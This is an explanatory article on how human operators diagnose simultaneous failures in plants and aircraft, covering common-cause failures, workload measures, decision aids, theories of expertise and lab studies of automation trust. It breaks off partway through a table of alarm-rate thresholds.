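# Human operators facing simultaneous system failures: the evidence on diagnosis, workload and AI-assisted decisions

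## What operators face when several systems fail at once

Automatic systems do most of the moment-to-moment control in aircraft, power stations, chemical plants and electricity grids, while human operators monitor them and step in when something breaks. Usually one thing breaks at a time. Simultaneous failures can be much harder to handle than the same faults one by one, because the symptoms mix and operators have to divide their attention among them. They must work out what is wrong, decide what to deal with first and judge which instruments and computer aids to trust, sometimes within minutes. Most of the research on how they do this comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines.

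### The operator as supervisor

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing a job that a person used to do. The person usually stays but takes on a different role, which engineers call supervisory control. The article *Supervisory control* takes its strict definition from the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which a computer runs the control loop while the operator programs it from time to time and continually gets information back. With an autopilot, for example, the pilot enters an altitude, and the computer repeatedly measures the aircraft's height, compares it with the target and moves the control surfaces.

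In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Supervisors diagnose and intervene only when something goes wrong, so those with reliable equipment get little practice at either.

In an emergency, operators' work narrows to detecting the problem, explaining it, choosing a response and carrying it out. Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF)*, a research report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, take these four tasks from earlier work on nuclear control rooms, where their formal names are monitoring and detection, situation assessment, response planning and response implementation.

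In a hypothetical chemical plant, two pumps, A and B, draw cooling water from a tank and push it around a hot reactor vessel. Two gauges show the tank's water level, and a computer opens the inlet valve whenever the level drops. Pump A stops. An alarm sounds, and the operator sees that the cooling flow has halved (detect). The flow meter could be wrong, so she checks the current in the pump's motor, finds it at zero and concludes that the pump really has stopped (explain). This step, building an explanation of what the plant is doing, is called situation assessment. She decides to run pump B harder rather than turn the reactor down (choose). Then she raises pump B's speed and watches the flow come back (act).

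Written emergency operating procedures set out the checks and actions a crew must follow, so the crew has much less to decide. This helps only if the crew has picked the right procedure, and a wrong diagnosis can lead it to carry out the wrong one faithfully. Operators also have to find the right screen or document. Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, studied Australian grid operators who each worked with seven screens. When something unexpected happened, these operators had to search by hand through hundreds of word-processor files for the right procedure.

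### Four ways for failures to come together

In the same plant, both level gauges connect to the tank through one small pipe. If that pipe leaks, the pressure in it falls and both gauges read low even though the tank is full. This is a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail or give false readings because of one shared fault. Checking one instrument against another is normally good practice, but here it doesn't reveal the error because both gauges are wrong in the same way. The computer uses the same gauges, so it opens the inlet valve and overfills the tank.

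Common causes also make spare equipment less reliable than it would be if failures were independent. Suppose each gauge fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both gauges fail on the same day once in a million days (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). If a leak in the shared pipe disables both on one day in 10,000, double failures become about a hundred times as common.

Common-cause failures are rare enough that countries pool their records. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 2,197 events in nuclear plants. Many only impaired the equipment, but in 173 events every component in a redundant group failed. The records span about 209,000 years of operation, counting each group of similar components separately, so each group averaged roughly one event per century and one complete failure per 1,200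 years. Level-measuring equipment accounts for 178 events, 10 of them complete failures. Human actions in design or operation, rather than manufacturing defects, were the main causes of the complete failures.

In a cascade, one failure causes the next. Suppose pump A seizes. Pump B takes on the whole flow, overheats and cuts out, and the reactor temperature climbs until a relief valve opens. By the time the operator has looked over the panel, several alarms are on, and the oldest one signals the failure that caused the rest. Engineers call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than a person can assess them. Restarting pump A is no longer enough, because pump B is hot and the relief valve is open. Cascades can also happen too fast for people to respond. Afzal and colleagues recount that bad weather damaged a power line in South Australia in September 2016, and 90 seconds later the whole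 state had lost power.

In a coincidence, the faults are unrelated. Pump A stops, and within the same ten minutes a valve that feeds raw material into the reactor sticks open. Both faults raise the temperature. When the operator finds the stopped pump, it seems to explain everything. She learns otherwise only when pump B restores the flow and the temperature keeps rising. By then she may be in cognitive lockup, staying with the first fault while a later one goes unattended. Coincidences are less rare than the multiplication above suggests, because a large plant has thousands of parts and a fault can go unnoticed for weeks until a second one occurs.

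The last case is the masked failure, where another fault or a failed instrument hides the usual signs. Suppose one of the tank's gauges is out for repair and the other has jammed at 60 percent when the tank starts to leak. The level falls, but the low-level alarm never sounds and the screen looks normal. The remaining clue is a slight drop in pressure at the pump inlets as the water above them falls.

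These categories overlap, since a common-cause fault in the gauges can mask a leak and a coincidence can start a cascade. The operator cannot tell at first which situation she is in, but the distinctions matter because they require different responses. If the tank is full and two gauges are wrong, she needs to distrust readings even when they match. She needs to look for a second cause when there is a stuck valve behind a dead pump.

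### Workload and how researchers measure it

All this takes mental effort, and people have a limited capacity for it. Workload is the share of that capacity that a task takes up. Longo and colleagues (2022) collected 68 other definitions in *Human Mental Workload*. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, describe a continuing dispute over whether workload is one thing or a label for several.

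The most popular measure is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed it for aviation in the 1980s, and NASA now lists supervisory and process control among its uses. People rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales. Suppose the plant operator gives these ratings after a double failure:

| Scale | Rating |
|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 |
| Physical demand | 20 |
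| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 90 |
| Performance (a high number means she thinks she did badly) | 50 |
| Effort | 70 |
| Frustration | 50 |

The simple version of the index, the raw TLX, is the unweighted mean:

(80 + 20 + 90 + 50 + 70 + 50) / 6 = 360 / 6 = 60

In the original version, the operator also goes through all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. A scale's weight is the number of times she picks it. If the weights are 4, 0, 5, 2, 3 and 1, in the order of the table, the weighted score is 1,130 / 15, or about 75, compared with a raw score of 60 from the same ratings. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, found a similar gap in a small online study. The seven people who completed the full version averaged 52 raw and 65 weighted.

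It is unclear which version is better. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, looked at 29 studies that compared them, found the raw version sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive, and concluded that "you can take your pick". Babaei and colleagues say the raw version is now recommended. Researchers are also still asking whether all six scales are needed, as Mansikka and Virtanen (2026) did for pilots in simulators in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*.

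A workload score of 60 is above the average of 42 that Babaei and colleagues cite from a review of 556 papers, though the average varies by field and technology. People who did nothing but wait have scored 12 and 15. Hart thought researchers were a long way from a useful "redline", a score above which workload is too high. The ratings also seem to follow an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than 60.

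For emergencies I would put the timing problem ahead of all of these.

The operator gives one set of ratings, usually afterwards, for a whole scenario that may have included nine calm minutes and one very difficult one. Babaei and colleagues note that the peak, average and total load probably all affect the ratings, in unknown proportions. A shorter scale, the Instantaneous Self-Assessment, prompts operators for a rating from 1 to 5 while they work, but Hughes and colleagues warn that these interruptions can change the performance being studied.

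Secondary tasks measure spare capacity more directly. The operator might press a button at every tone while running the plant, and slower presses suggest that the plant is taking more of her attention. According to Longo and colleagues, the extra task can disturb the main one, and the method detects only large changes in workload.

Physiological measures, such as heart rate, pupil size and the brain's electrical activity, can be recorded continuously without questioning the operator. Tao, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload*, found 78 such measures in 91 studies. About 72 percent of the reported results showed a statistically significant link with workload, but no measure worked in every situation, and the median study had only 16 participants. These measures also respond to things other than workload. *Measuring mental workload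 in assistive wearable devices* describes a case in which squatting, rather than thinking, raised the heart rate. Startle, the brief reflex to a sudden stimulus, can also raise it. *Measurement of Mental Workload in Clinical Medicine* describes a person whose heart rate rose before a simulated problem and fell once it arrived, presumably because the problem was milder than expected. Longo and colleagues report that pupil size stops responding once a person is overloaded, which is an important flaw when studying simultaneous failures.

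Performance can't replace any of these workload measures, because a crew can keep results steady for a while by trying harder. Hart points out that dull monitoring can produce very high workload ratings. The different measures often don't change together, so a finding that "workload rose" depends on which measure was used.

### What a decision aid does

A decision aid is a rule-based or machine-learning system that diagnoses a problem or recommends an action to a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four stages that roughly match the operator's four jobs: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In the pump cascade, an aid that acquires information could filter the alarms and put pump A at the top of the list. One that analyses it could offer a diagnosis,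 such as "pump A seized, pump B overloaded". One that selects decisions could recommend turning the reactor down, and one that also carries them out could turn it down itself.

The level of automation describes how much of a task the machine does and whether it needs the person's consent before acting. Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-step scale in 1978. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests one action and carries it out if the person approves. One step up, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At the highest level, it acts without regard to the person.

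An aid can have different levels of automation at different stages. For example, it might filter alarms automatically but need permission to move a valve. The operator then cannot veto the removal of an alarm she never saw. Faults in the instruments that feed an aid also affect its output. With the leaking gauge pipe, a diagnostic program would report that the tank was draining, supported by two matching readings. An operator who follows such wrong advice, or who misses a problem because the aid did not report it, shows automation bias. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. In this case, the operator has to judge the aid as well as the plant.

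### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers can't cause failures in a working reactor to study how the crew responds, so they rely on substitutes. Laboratory experiments offer control and plenty of participants but are less realistic. Hughes and colleagues trained university students to act as reactor operators on simplified panels. They disconnected the simulator's physics model so that the plant would behave the same way for every student, and limited the work to checking instruments, watching a gauge for changes and operating controls. Watching the gauge produced the highest workload. The researchers left out situation assessment because it needs expertise that students lack, but it is the task that mixed symptoms make hardest.

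Full-simulator studies with professional crews include diagnosis, which some other studies leave out. Their samples are small because licensed operators and simulator time are scarce. Crews are also hard to compare because they take different paths through the same scenario. In addition, they know that a simulator session is likely to involve problems.

Accident investigations deal with real danger and real equipment, but they suffer from hindsight because the investigator, unlike the crew, knows which of the many alarms mattered. Accident files also over-represent failure, since a crew that resolves a double fault in five minutes may leave little record beyond a maintenance entry.

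Field studies observe people at work, where the researcher cannot choose what breaks. Afzal and colleagues recorded operators' heart activity and eye movements in the grid control room and found higher workload during unexpected events than during normal operation. Those events combined a harder problem with time pressure, searches for documents and more talking between operators, so the researchers could not measure how much each one contributed.

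## Theories of why simultaneous failures are hard to handle

Simultaneous failures are hard to handle partly because faults can combine in so many ways. A system with 20 components has 20 possible single faults, 190 possible pairs (20 × 19 / 2) and 1,140 possible triples (20 × 19 × 18 / 6). An operator who has to consider pairs as well as single faults has 210 possible explanations to consider instead of 20.

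Symptoms may also rule out only a few of these explanations. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) illustrates this with a circuit of three multipliers and two adders. Each multiplier should put out 6. Adder 1 sums multipliers 1 and 2, and adder 2 sums multipliers 2 and 3, so both adders should show 12. Adder 1 shows 10 and adder 2 shows 12. A fault in either adder 1 or multiplier 1 alone would explain this. A fault in multiplier 2 alone would not, because multiplier 2 feeds both adders, and if it put out 4, adder 2 would be wrong too. But multiplier 2 could still be broken if a second fault, in multiplier 3 or adder 2, added the missing 2 back. The five parts can be working or broken in 32 combinations, and the two readings rule out only five of them.

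The next step is to measure the output of multiplier 1, which separates the two single-fault explanations. This method assumes that readings stay the same during the search, but in a reactor that is heating up, they change. Daigle, Koutsoukos and Biswas (2007), in *A Qualitative Approach to Multiple Fault Isolation in Continuous Systems*, point out that faults in continuously changing systems can also mask or compensate for each other. Assuming that there is only one fault can then lead to a wrong diagnosis or none.

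### Why operators look for one cause

Even so, operators are usually right to look for a single cause first. Suppose each of the 20 components has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty on a given day, independently of the others. There are more possible pairs of faults than single faults, but any particular pair is about a thousand times less likely than any particular single fault. So on about 99 of every 100 days with a fault, only one component is faulty.

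Common causes strengthen the case. Reliability engineers often describe them with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of a component's failures come from a cause that also disables its twin. If each of two pumps fails with probability p, then:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers the shared cause and the second covers two separate failures. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1:

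0.0001 + 0.0009² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.0001

This is the same hundredfold increase as with the two level gauges. The shared cause accounts for about 99 percent of the double failures, so an operator who finds both pumps stopped should first check what they have in common, such as their power supply.

A β of 0.1 is cautiously high for pumps. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses US nuclear data for 2006–2020 to estimate the share of start failures in motor-driven pumps that involve two pumps at once at about 0.011. This share differs slightly from β because it counts failure events. If it is used as a rough substitute for β, double failures are about 12 times as likely as they would be if the pumps failed independently, and the shared cause still explains around nine in ten of them.

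The odds of a double failure change once the operator has confirmed one fault. In the earlier example of a stopped pump and a stuck valve, she already knows that pump A has failed, so the chance that both have failed is now the chance that the valve is stuck, which is 1 in 1,000. If the temperature keeps rising after she restores the flow, a single cause no longer explains what she sees, however likely it was at the start. Combinations should also make up more than 1 in 100 of the cases that become serious, because designers try to make plants survive any single failure.

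### A leak that seemed to explain everything

Woods, Pople and Roth (1990), in *The Cognitive Environment Simulation as a Tool for Modeling Human Performance*, tried to simulate how an operator gets from readings to an intention to act. Their program, CES, received 188 readings every ten seconds from a detailed simulator of a nuclear plant. It stored links between causes and effects, each with a strength from 1 to 5 in each direction. For example, a leak strongly implies a falling water level, but the reverse link is weaker. When known influences could not explain a change in a reading, CES searched for a fault that could. It then proposed actions, which a person carried out on the simulator.

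The researchers tested CES on a ruptured steam generator tube. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water. A rupture lets radioactive water into the steam side, where it normally sets off a radiation alarm. In the first run, the rupture was the only fault, and CES identified it within two minutes. Human crews take about one minute on average.

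In the second run, the researchers cut the power for about a minute. This disabled the radiation alarm, which was the best clue, and damaged the seals on the reactor's coolant pumps, so two leaks were now draining the same water. In CES's knowledge base, a seal leak lowers the water level only moderately.

CES found the seal leak 140 seconds into the run, calculated that the leak explained only part of the falling level, and kept searching. At 480 seconds, the water in one steam generator was rising even though its supply was off, and CES identified the rupture.

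The third run used the same readings, but the researchers deleted the limit on how much a seal leak could lower the level. CES attributed the whole fall to the seal leak and did not diagnose the rupture. At 230 seconds it also recommended reopening valves closed as a precaution against a rupture. Reopening them could have released radioactive steam.

Only one piece of knowledge changed between the second and third runs, so extra workload or stress can't explain the difference between them. The experiment is good evidence that a knowledge gap is enough to cause the error. It is weaker evidence that the same gap causes the error in people, because the researchers wrote the program's knowledge by hand for this family of accidents.

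Real crews did better, but they were slow. Six experienced crews who faced a rupture without the radiation alarm took 4.5 to 20 minutes to identify it. Three pairs of training instructors, who also faced the seal leak, took 13, 17 and 18 minutes. The researchers did not time everyone from the same point, so the difference between the groups does not show how much time the seal leak added. One pair of instructors saw that the level in one steam generator was much higher than in the others but did not at first recognise this as abnormal.

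### Rules, recognition and new combinations

Woods and colleagues call the knowledge missing from the third run "process feel", a sense of how large an effect each fault should have. People develop it through experience. Theories of expertise differ over what else experience provides and what happens when a situation falls outside it.

The engineer Jens Rasmussen, in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), distinguishes three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, needs no conscious control. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar sign and applies a stored rule or written procedure. When no rule fits, the person has to use knowledge-based behaviour, reasoning from a mental model of how the system works and testing plans mentally before trying them.

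Several faults can push an operator to the third level even if she has a good rule for each one. In the cascade that starts with pump A, the rule for a hot reactor is to get more flow out of pump B, but the rule for an overheating pump is to slow it down, so she can't follow both. A procedure for every pair of faults would resolve such conflicts, but a system with 20 components would need 190 procedures.

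Operators may also keep looking for a rule that does not exist. Rasmussen cites the operators' testimony to Congress about the serious accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the US in 1979. One of them, Faust, explained that the crew was trying to work out which of several procedures applied, but that a procedure for their situation had "not been written, in fact."

Experts fare better in Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, which he and his colleagues developed in the mid-1980s by studying fire commanders. According to the model, an experienced commander recognises a fire as typical of a certain kind, thinks of the action that usually goes with it, checks whether it would work here and, if so, does it. Klein and Calderwood, in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, report this kind of recognition in over 80 percent of cases, and signs that the commander had compared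 options in fewer than 12 percent.

The commanders had about 20 years of experience, and the researchers deliberately studied their most difficult cases. Even in these, the commanders made about 80 percent of their decisions in less than a minute, Klein recalls in an account published by the USDA Forest Service. But these figures describe how the commanders decided and give little indication of how often they were right. The figures also depend on what people can report about their own thinking, and the commanders at first insisted that they never made decisions and simply followed procedures.

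For familiar emergencies, Rasmussen's and Klein's accounts fit together well. A new combination of faults can cause recognition to fail in two ways. The situation may resemble nothing the operator has seen, in which case she knows that she does not recognize it and can start reasoning from first principles. It is more dangerous when the situation resembles one familiar fault, because she may act within a minute and be wrong. This is close to what happened in the third CES run.

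Expert pattern recognition helps directly only if the expert has met the pattern before. Knowledge of single faults can still help indirectly, because someone who knows how much water a seal leak loses can tell when the leak is too small to explain the readings. With 20 possible faults, operators would have to learn 20 effects instead of 190 pairs. This help seems limited, since the instructors presumably knew the plant well and still needed at least 13 minutes.

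### Attention, stress and surprise

Operators could make all of the errors above even when they are calm and have nothing else to do. Other theories concern the effects of being busy or frightened.

Wickens (2008) argues in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* that people have several partly separate mental resources. Two tasks interfere more if both involve perceiving and thinking (as opposed to acting), if both are spatial or both verbal, if both use the eyes or both the ears, and if both need the focused vision used for reading. A simple version of his model gives interference a score from 0 to 8. Each task adds 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult, and each of the four kinds of overlap adds 1 point.

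Suppose the plant operator is diagnosing a temperature rise from graphs (difficult) while reading a list of alarms (easy). The tasks overlap in every way except that the graphs are spatial and the list is verbal, so the score is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. If a colleague reads the alarms aloud, the two visual overlaps disappear and the score falls to 4. Diagnosing two difficult faults from two sets of graphs scores the maximum of 8.

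In a driving simulator, a slightly modified version of the model accounted for 98 percent of the variance in drivers' responses to hazards and 92 percent of the variance in their performance on a secondary task. These figures come from only nine experimental conditions, however, and the model predicted lane keeping badly. Wickens stresses that the model ranks situations by difficulty but does not give a threshold for unacceptable performance. The score also does not show which task will suffer, because that depends on how people divide their attention, which they often do poorly.

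Attentional narrowing is one proposed reason. The psychologist J. A. Easterbrook suggested in 1959 that strong emotion reduces the range of cues people use, and that they drop the peripheral ones first. This may help an operator who is dealing with a single fault, because she ignores irrelevant readings, but if there is a second fault, the readings she ignores may be the only sign of it.

Cognitive lockup can look like narrowing to an observer, but it does not require stress. An operator might stay with the first fault because she has nearly fixed it, because switching would mean having to understand a different problem, or because she thinks it explains the other symptoms too. The right remedy probably depends on the cause. More time and a calmer room should reduce narrowing, while a prompt to switch might be enough if she is absorbed in the first fault. If she thinks there is no second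 fault, she needs evidence that the first one is too small to explain what she sees. Laboratory experiments have tested some of these explanations.

Startle and surprise are also easy to confuse. Startle passes quickly, while surprise can last until the person finds a new explanation. Surprise slows people down, but it also prompts them to look again. A second fault may cause neither reaction. It won't startle operators if it starts gradually, and it won't surprise them if the first fault seems to explain its symptoms. In the third CES run, the program stopped treating the falling water level as unexpected as soon as it attributed the drop to the seal leak.

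A popular curve shaped like an upside-down U combines many of these ideas, with performance best at moderate stress and worse on either side. The evidence for it is much weaker than its popularity suggests. Textbooks usually trace it to a 1908 experiment in which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson used electric shocks to train mice to tell a light box from a dark one. That task is very different from diagnosing a fault in a control room, and only some of the results fit the curve. On the harder versions of the task, the mice learned fastest with medium shocks, but on the easiest version they learned faster as the shocks got stronger.

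The main problem with applying the curve to people is that no agreed scale of stress would place a crew on it in advance. A crew's position can only be inferred afterwards from its performance, as past the peak if it did badly or near it if it did well. The right-hand side is plausible because overloaded people do perform worse, but Wickens's model explains that without referring to stress. Bored operators do miss things, which fits the left-hand side, but Hart pointed out that monitoring can be both dull and demanding, so boredom may not belong at the low end of the scale. The curve therefore can't be used to predict whether a second fault will make a particular crew more alert or overwhelm it.

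### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Experience has so far been the best protection against a wrong diagnosis, and automation affects how much experience operators get. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the human part of the job harder.

She starts with designers, who may see operators as unreliable and want to remove them. But designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Designers also leave operators with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection, and usually include watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

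Taking over from an automated system requires manual skills, which fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one. When she adjusts a valve and the temperature swings, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she misjudged the adjustment. Correcting her own mistakes adds to her workload. Something is probably already wrong when she takes over, so she needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual.

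Diagnosis also depends on practice. People retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants were relying on former manual operators whose successors would never acquire the same skills. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Those who ran processes by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over suddenly has to make decisions without that preparation.

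Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace this watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. And if engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person has no good way to check those decisions.

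Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, which keeps the readings normal until the controller can compensate no further. In the plant with the cooling tank, the computer would respond to a small leak by letting in more water, and the level would look fine until water leaked out faster than the inlet could replace it. The operator would then take over late, with a large leak and little idea of when it began.

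Training only partly solves this, because instructors cannot simulate faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies, since practice at recognising known faults does not prepare people for unknown ones. Written procedures cannot cover every fault either, so plants train operators to follow instructions but rely on their intelligence when the instructions do not cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to human factors as a field, which tends to treat variation in human performance as a defect even though its solutions depend on people adapting.

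Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies, some of which found that automation helped. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots dealing with aircraft emergencies planned further ahead with the autopilot on, presumably because it freed them to think. This fits Wickens's account, in which removing one task leaves capacity for another. Automation may therefore help an operator during a double failure but also deprive her beforehand of the practice she needs to diagnose it.

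Operators get less practice as equipment improves, which is why Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training. Ma and colleagues found that common-cause events in US nuclear plants fell from an average of 32.8 a year in 1997 to 2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017 to 2020. Complete failures occurred only about once every two years in the later period, so most operators are unlikely to see one outside a simulator.

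## Laboratory experiments on several faults and high alarm rates

In a laboratory, a participant can face more faults in an afternoon than a control room might produce in ten years. Experimenters also choose when a second fault begins and whether it is related to the first, so they can test explanations that are hard to separate when studying accidents.

### Staying with the first fault

In *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making* (1996), Kerstholt, Passenier and Schuffel looked for cognitive lockup in a ship control task. Four subsystems ran automatically, and participants stepped in when one drifted out of range. They had to request more information to diagnose the cause before making the right adjustment. The researchers varied how many disturbances occurred at once and how often each subsystem went wrong.

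Participants tended to carry on with the diagnosis they had started, even though they could have stabilised a second faulty subsystem first to give themselves more time to think. Stabilising it would be like shutting off the raw material in the chemical plant for a few minutes while investigating a stopped pump. While diagnosing, participants also neglected to monitor the other subsystems.

An alarm might help an operator who has stopped looking at the other subsystems, but it gives no new information to one who has seen the second fault and won't leave the first.

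The four subsystems were independent, so a fault in one couldn't explain a deviation in another. This makes it unlikely that participants ignored later faults only because the first seemed to explain them, which is what happened in the third CES run. People apparently lock up even when the symptoms of different faults don't mix. But participants differed widely in strategy and reasoning ability, so the average tendency is a poor guide to how any one operator will behave.

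Finishing the first fault before starting the second is often sensible. Suppose two faults take four minutes each to fix. An operator who fixes one and then the other finishes them at four and eight minutes. If she switches every minute, she finishes them at seven and eight minutes, even if switching takes no time. Staying with the first fault (lockup) becomes a mistake when the second is more urgent, or when a quick action would make the second safe to leave.

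In *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* (2016), Meike Jipp of the German Aerospace Center had 85 participants, all students according to EHS Today, monitor automated aircraft functions. In some trials a second failure followed the first, and participants reacted to it more slowly.

Jipp also gave the participants standard tests of working memory and sustained attention. People with higher scores reacted slightly faster to first failures, and their advantage grew with later failures. Jipp recommends considering these abilities when selecting operators. That may help less than the result suggests, because professional operators have already passed a selection process and probably vary less than students do. The experiment compared people who already differed, so it also doesn't show that memory training would make someone faster.

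### Automation failures that busy people miss

Sometimes the second fault is in the automation that was supposed to detect the first. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants in a flight simulation steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. They also had to detect any malfunctions the system missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

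Participants who had other tasks missed many more of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability was constant. This matters for simultaneous failures because the first fault creates competing work.

The researchers called the effect automation-induced complacency. *Lessons Lost* (2021), a review of this research, quotes a definition that refers to an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The name seems a little unfair to the participants, because it is reasonable to check a monitor less often when it is usually right and two other tasks need attention. Even someone who divides their time well will miss some failures.

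The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency occurs in both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. This is one of the better reasons to take the student experiments seriously. Practice that includes frequent automation failures might work better, since the participants whose automation kept changing were the ones who continued to check it.

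### When one aid errs, do people distrust the others?

A control room may have a separate aid for each pump or gauge. If one aid starts giving false alarms, the operator can distrust only that aid, which researchers call component-specific trust, or lose confidence in all of them, which is called system-wide trust. The second response would be harmful during a double failure, because she would stop using reliable aids when she needed them.

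In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 participants monitor two gauges while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. In their fuller 2010 study, the aids were 100, 85 or 75 percent reliable, and participants chose whether to agree with them. Participants seemed to combine their experiences into one reliability figure for the whole system instead of judging each aid separately.

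For example, someone who averages the reliability of a perfect aid and a 75 percent reliable aid will treat both as about 88 percent reliable. She will then doubt the perfect aid too often and the poor one too rarely, so averaging also encourages people to follow wrong advice.

With only two gauges, the unreliable aid made up half the system. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges, with aids that were 70 or 100 percent reliable. Participants performed better overall when they were told about the aids and given feedback, but they still largely treated the aids as a unit.

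In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) increased the number of gauges to eight. One aid was 70 percent reliable and the other seven were perfect. Distrust spread from the unreliable aid to the others, even though the average reliability was about 96 percent. It spread more when the unreliable aid gave false alarms than when it missed failures. False alarms made participants slower to act on the other aids' warnings and less willing to assume that all was well when those aids were silent.

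The largest published effects come from surveys. In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) asked 94 people online to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. Compared with people who imagined a normal flight, they gave lower trust ratings to the masks and to unrelated equipment such as the autopilot and landing gear. A second survey, of 120 people, used a faulty low-fuel light in a rental car instead and had similar results.

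The failure explained about 37 percent of the variance in overall trust in the first survey and 33 percent in the second, after allowing for other factors (partial eta squared). But these figures average over all five devices, including the broken one, so they don't measure how far distrust spread. People who said they felt more negative about failing automation lost more trust in the working devices. Age, gender and income did not predict the loss.

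Nobody in either survey used any equipment, and the respondents' distrust may have been reasonable. A passenger who sees the oxygen masks fall has some evidence about the airline's maintenance. Similarly, an operator who knows that one of the two level gauges on a leaking pipe is wrong should trust the other less. In the gauge experiments, the researchers treated spreading distrust as an error because they had made the aids fail independently. Operators in a real plant can't assume this, so they need to know which aids share sensors, power or software to judge how far to extend their distrust.

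The effect also isn't universal. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews two early experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray on a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. Trust in one subsystem could fall without affecting trust in the others. Those participants had several sessions over several days, whereas participants in most later studies spent about an hour with the system. People may start by judging the whole system and learn to judge its parts separately.

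Lopez and colleagues tried to speed this up by giving each part its own voice. Their 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students heard one assistant for the whole house, and half heard a different one for each room. The automation was perfect for the first 12 trials, but for the next 48 it got the living room right only 60 percent of the time.

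| Trust rating (0 to 100) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One voice: living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice: average of the three sound rooms | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices: living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices: average of the three sound rooms | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, trust in the fault-free rooms barely changed. With one voice it rose, the opposite of what the gauge studies found. The researchers still call this system-wide trust because a fault in one room changed opinions of the others, but it could equally be a contrast effect, with the fault-free rooms looking better next to a faulty one. Students may also have needed more than 12 trials to decide the automation worked, though that doesn't explain why trust rose only in the one-voice group.

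The number of voices did not significantly affect how much the students used the automation. Both groups delegated the living room less often after it became unreliable. These results are a reason for caution about trust ratings, because an operator's behaviour in an emergency matters more than her answers to a questionnaire afterwards.

Making components look different hasn't so far stopped distrust from spreading between them. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which distrust spread as much among four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape as it did among similar drones. *System-Wide Trust* (2022) notes that few, if any, studies have asked where users think one system ends and another begins. An operator might see a bank of alarms as one system and a diagnostic program as another, and where they draw that boundary would affect how far one bad alarm damages their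 confidence.

### How many alarms are too many?

Most plants use thresholds from two documents. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association published its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999, five years after an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales that followed an alarm flood. The International Society of Automation later adopted similar numbers in its standard, ISA-18.2. David Strobhar and Craig Harvey summarise both in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*:

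| Alarms per ten minutes | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Under 1 is the goal, 2 is manageable, 5 is probably too many | 1 to 2 |
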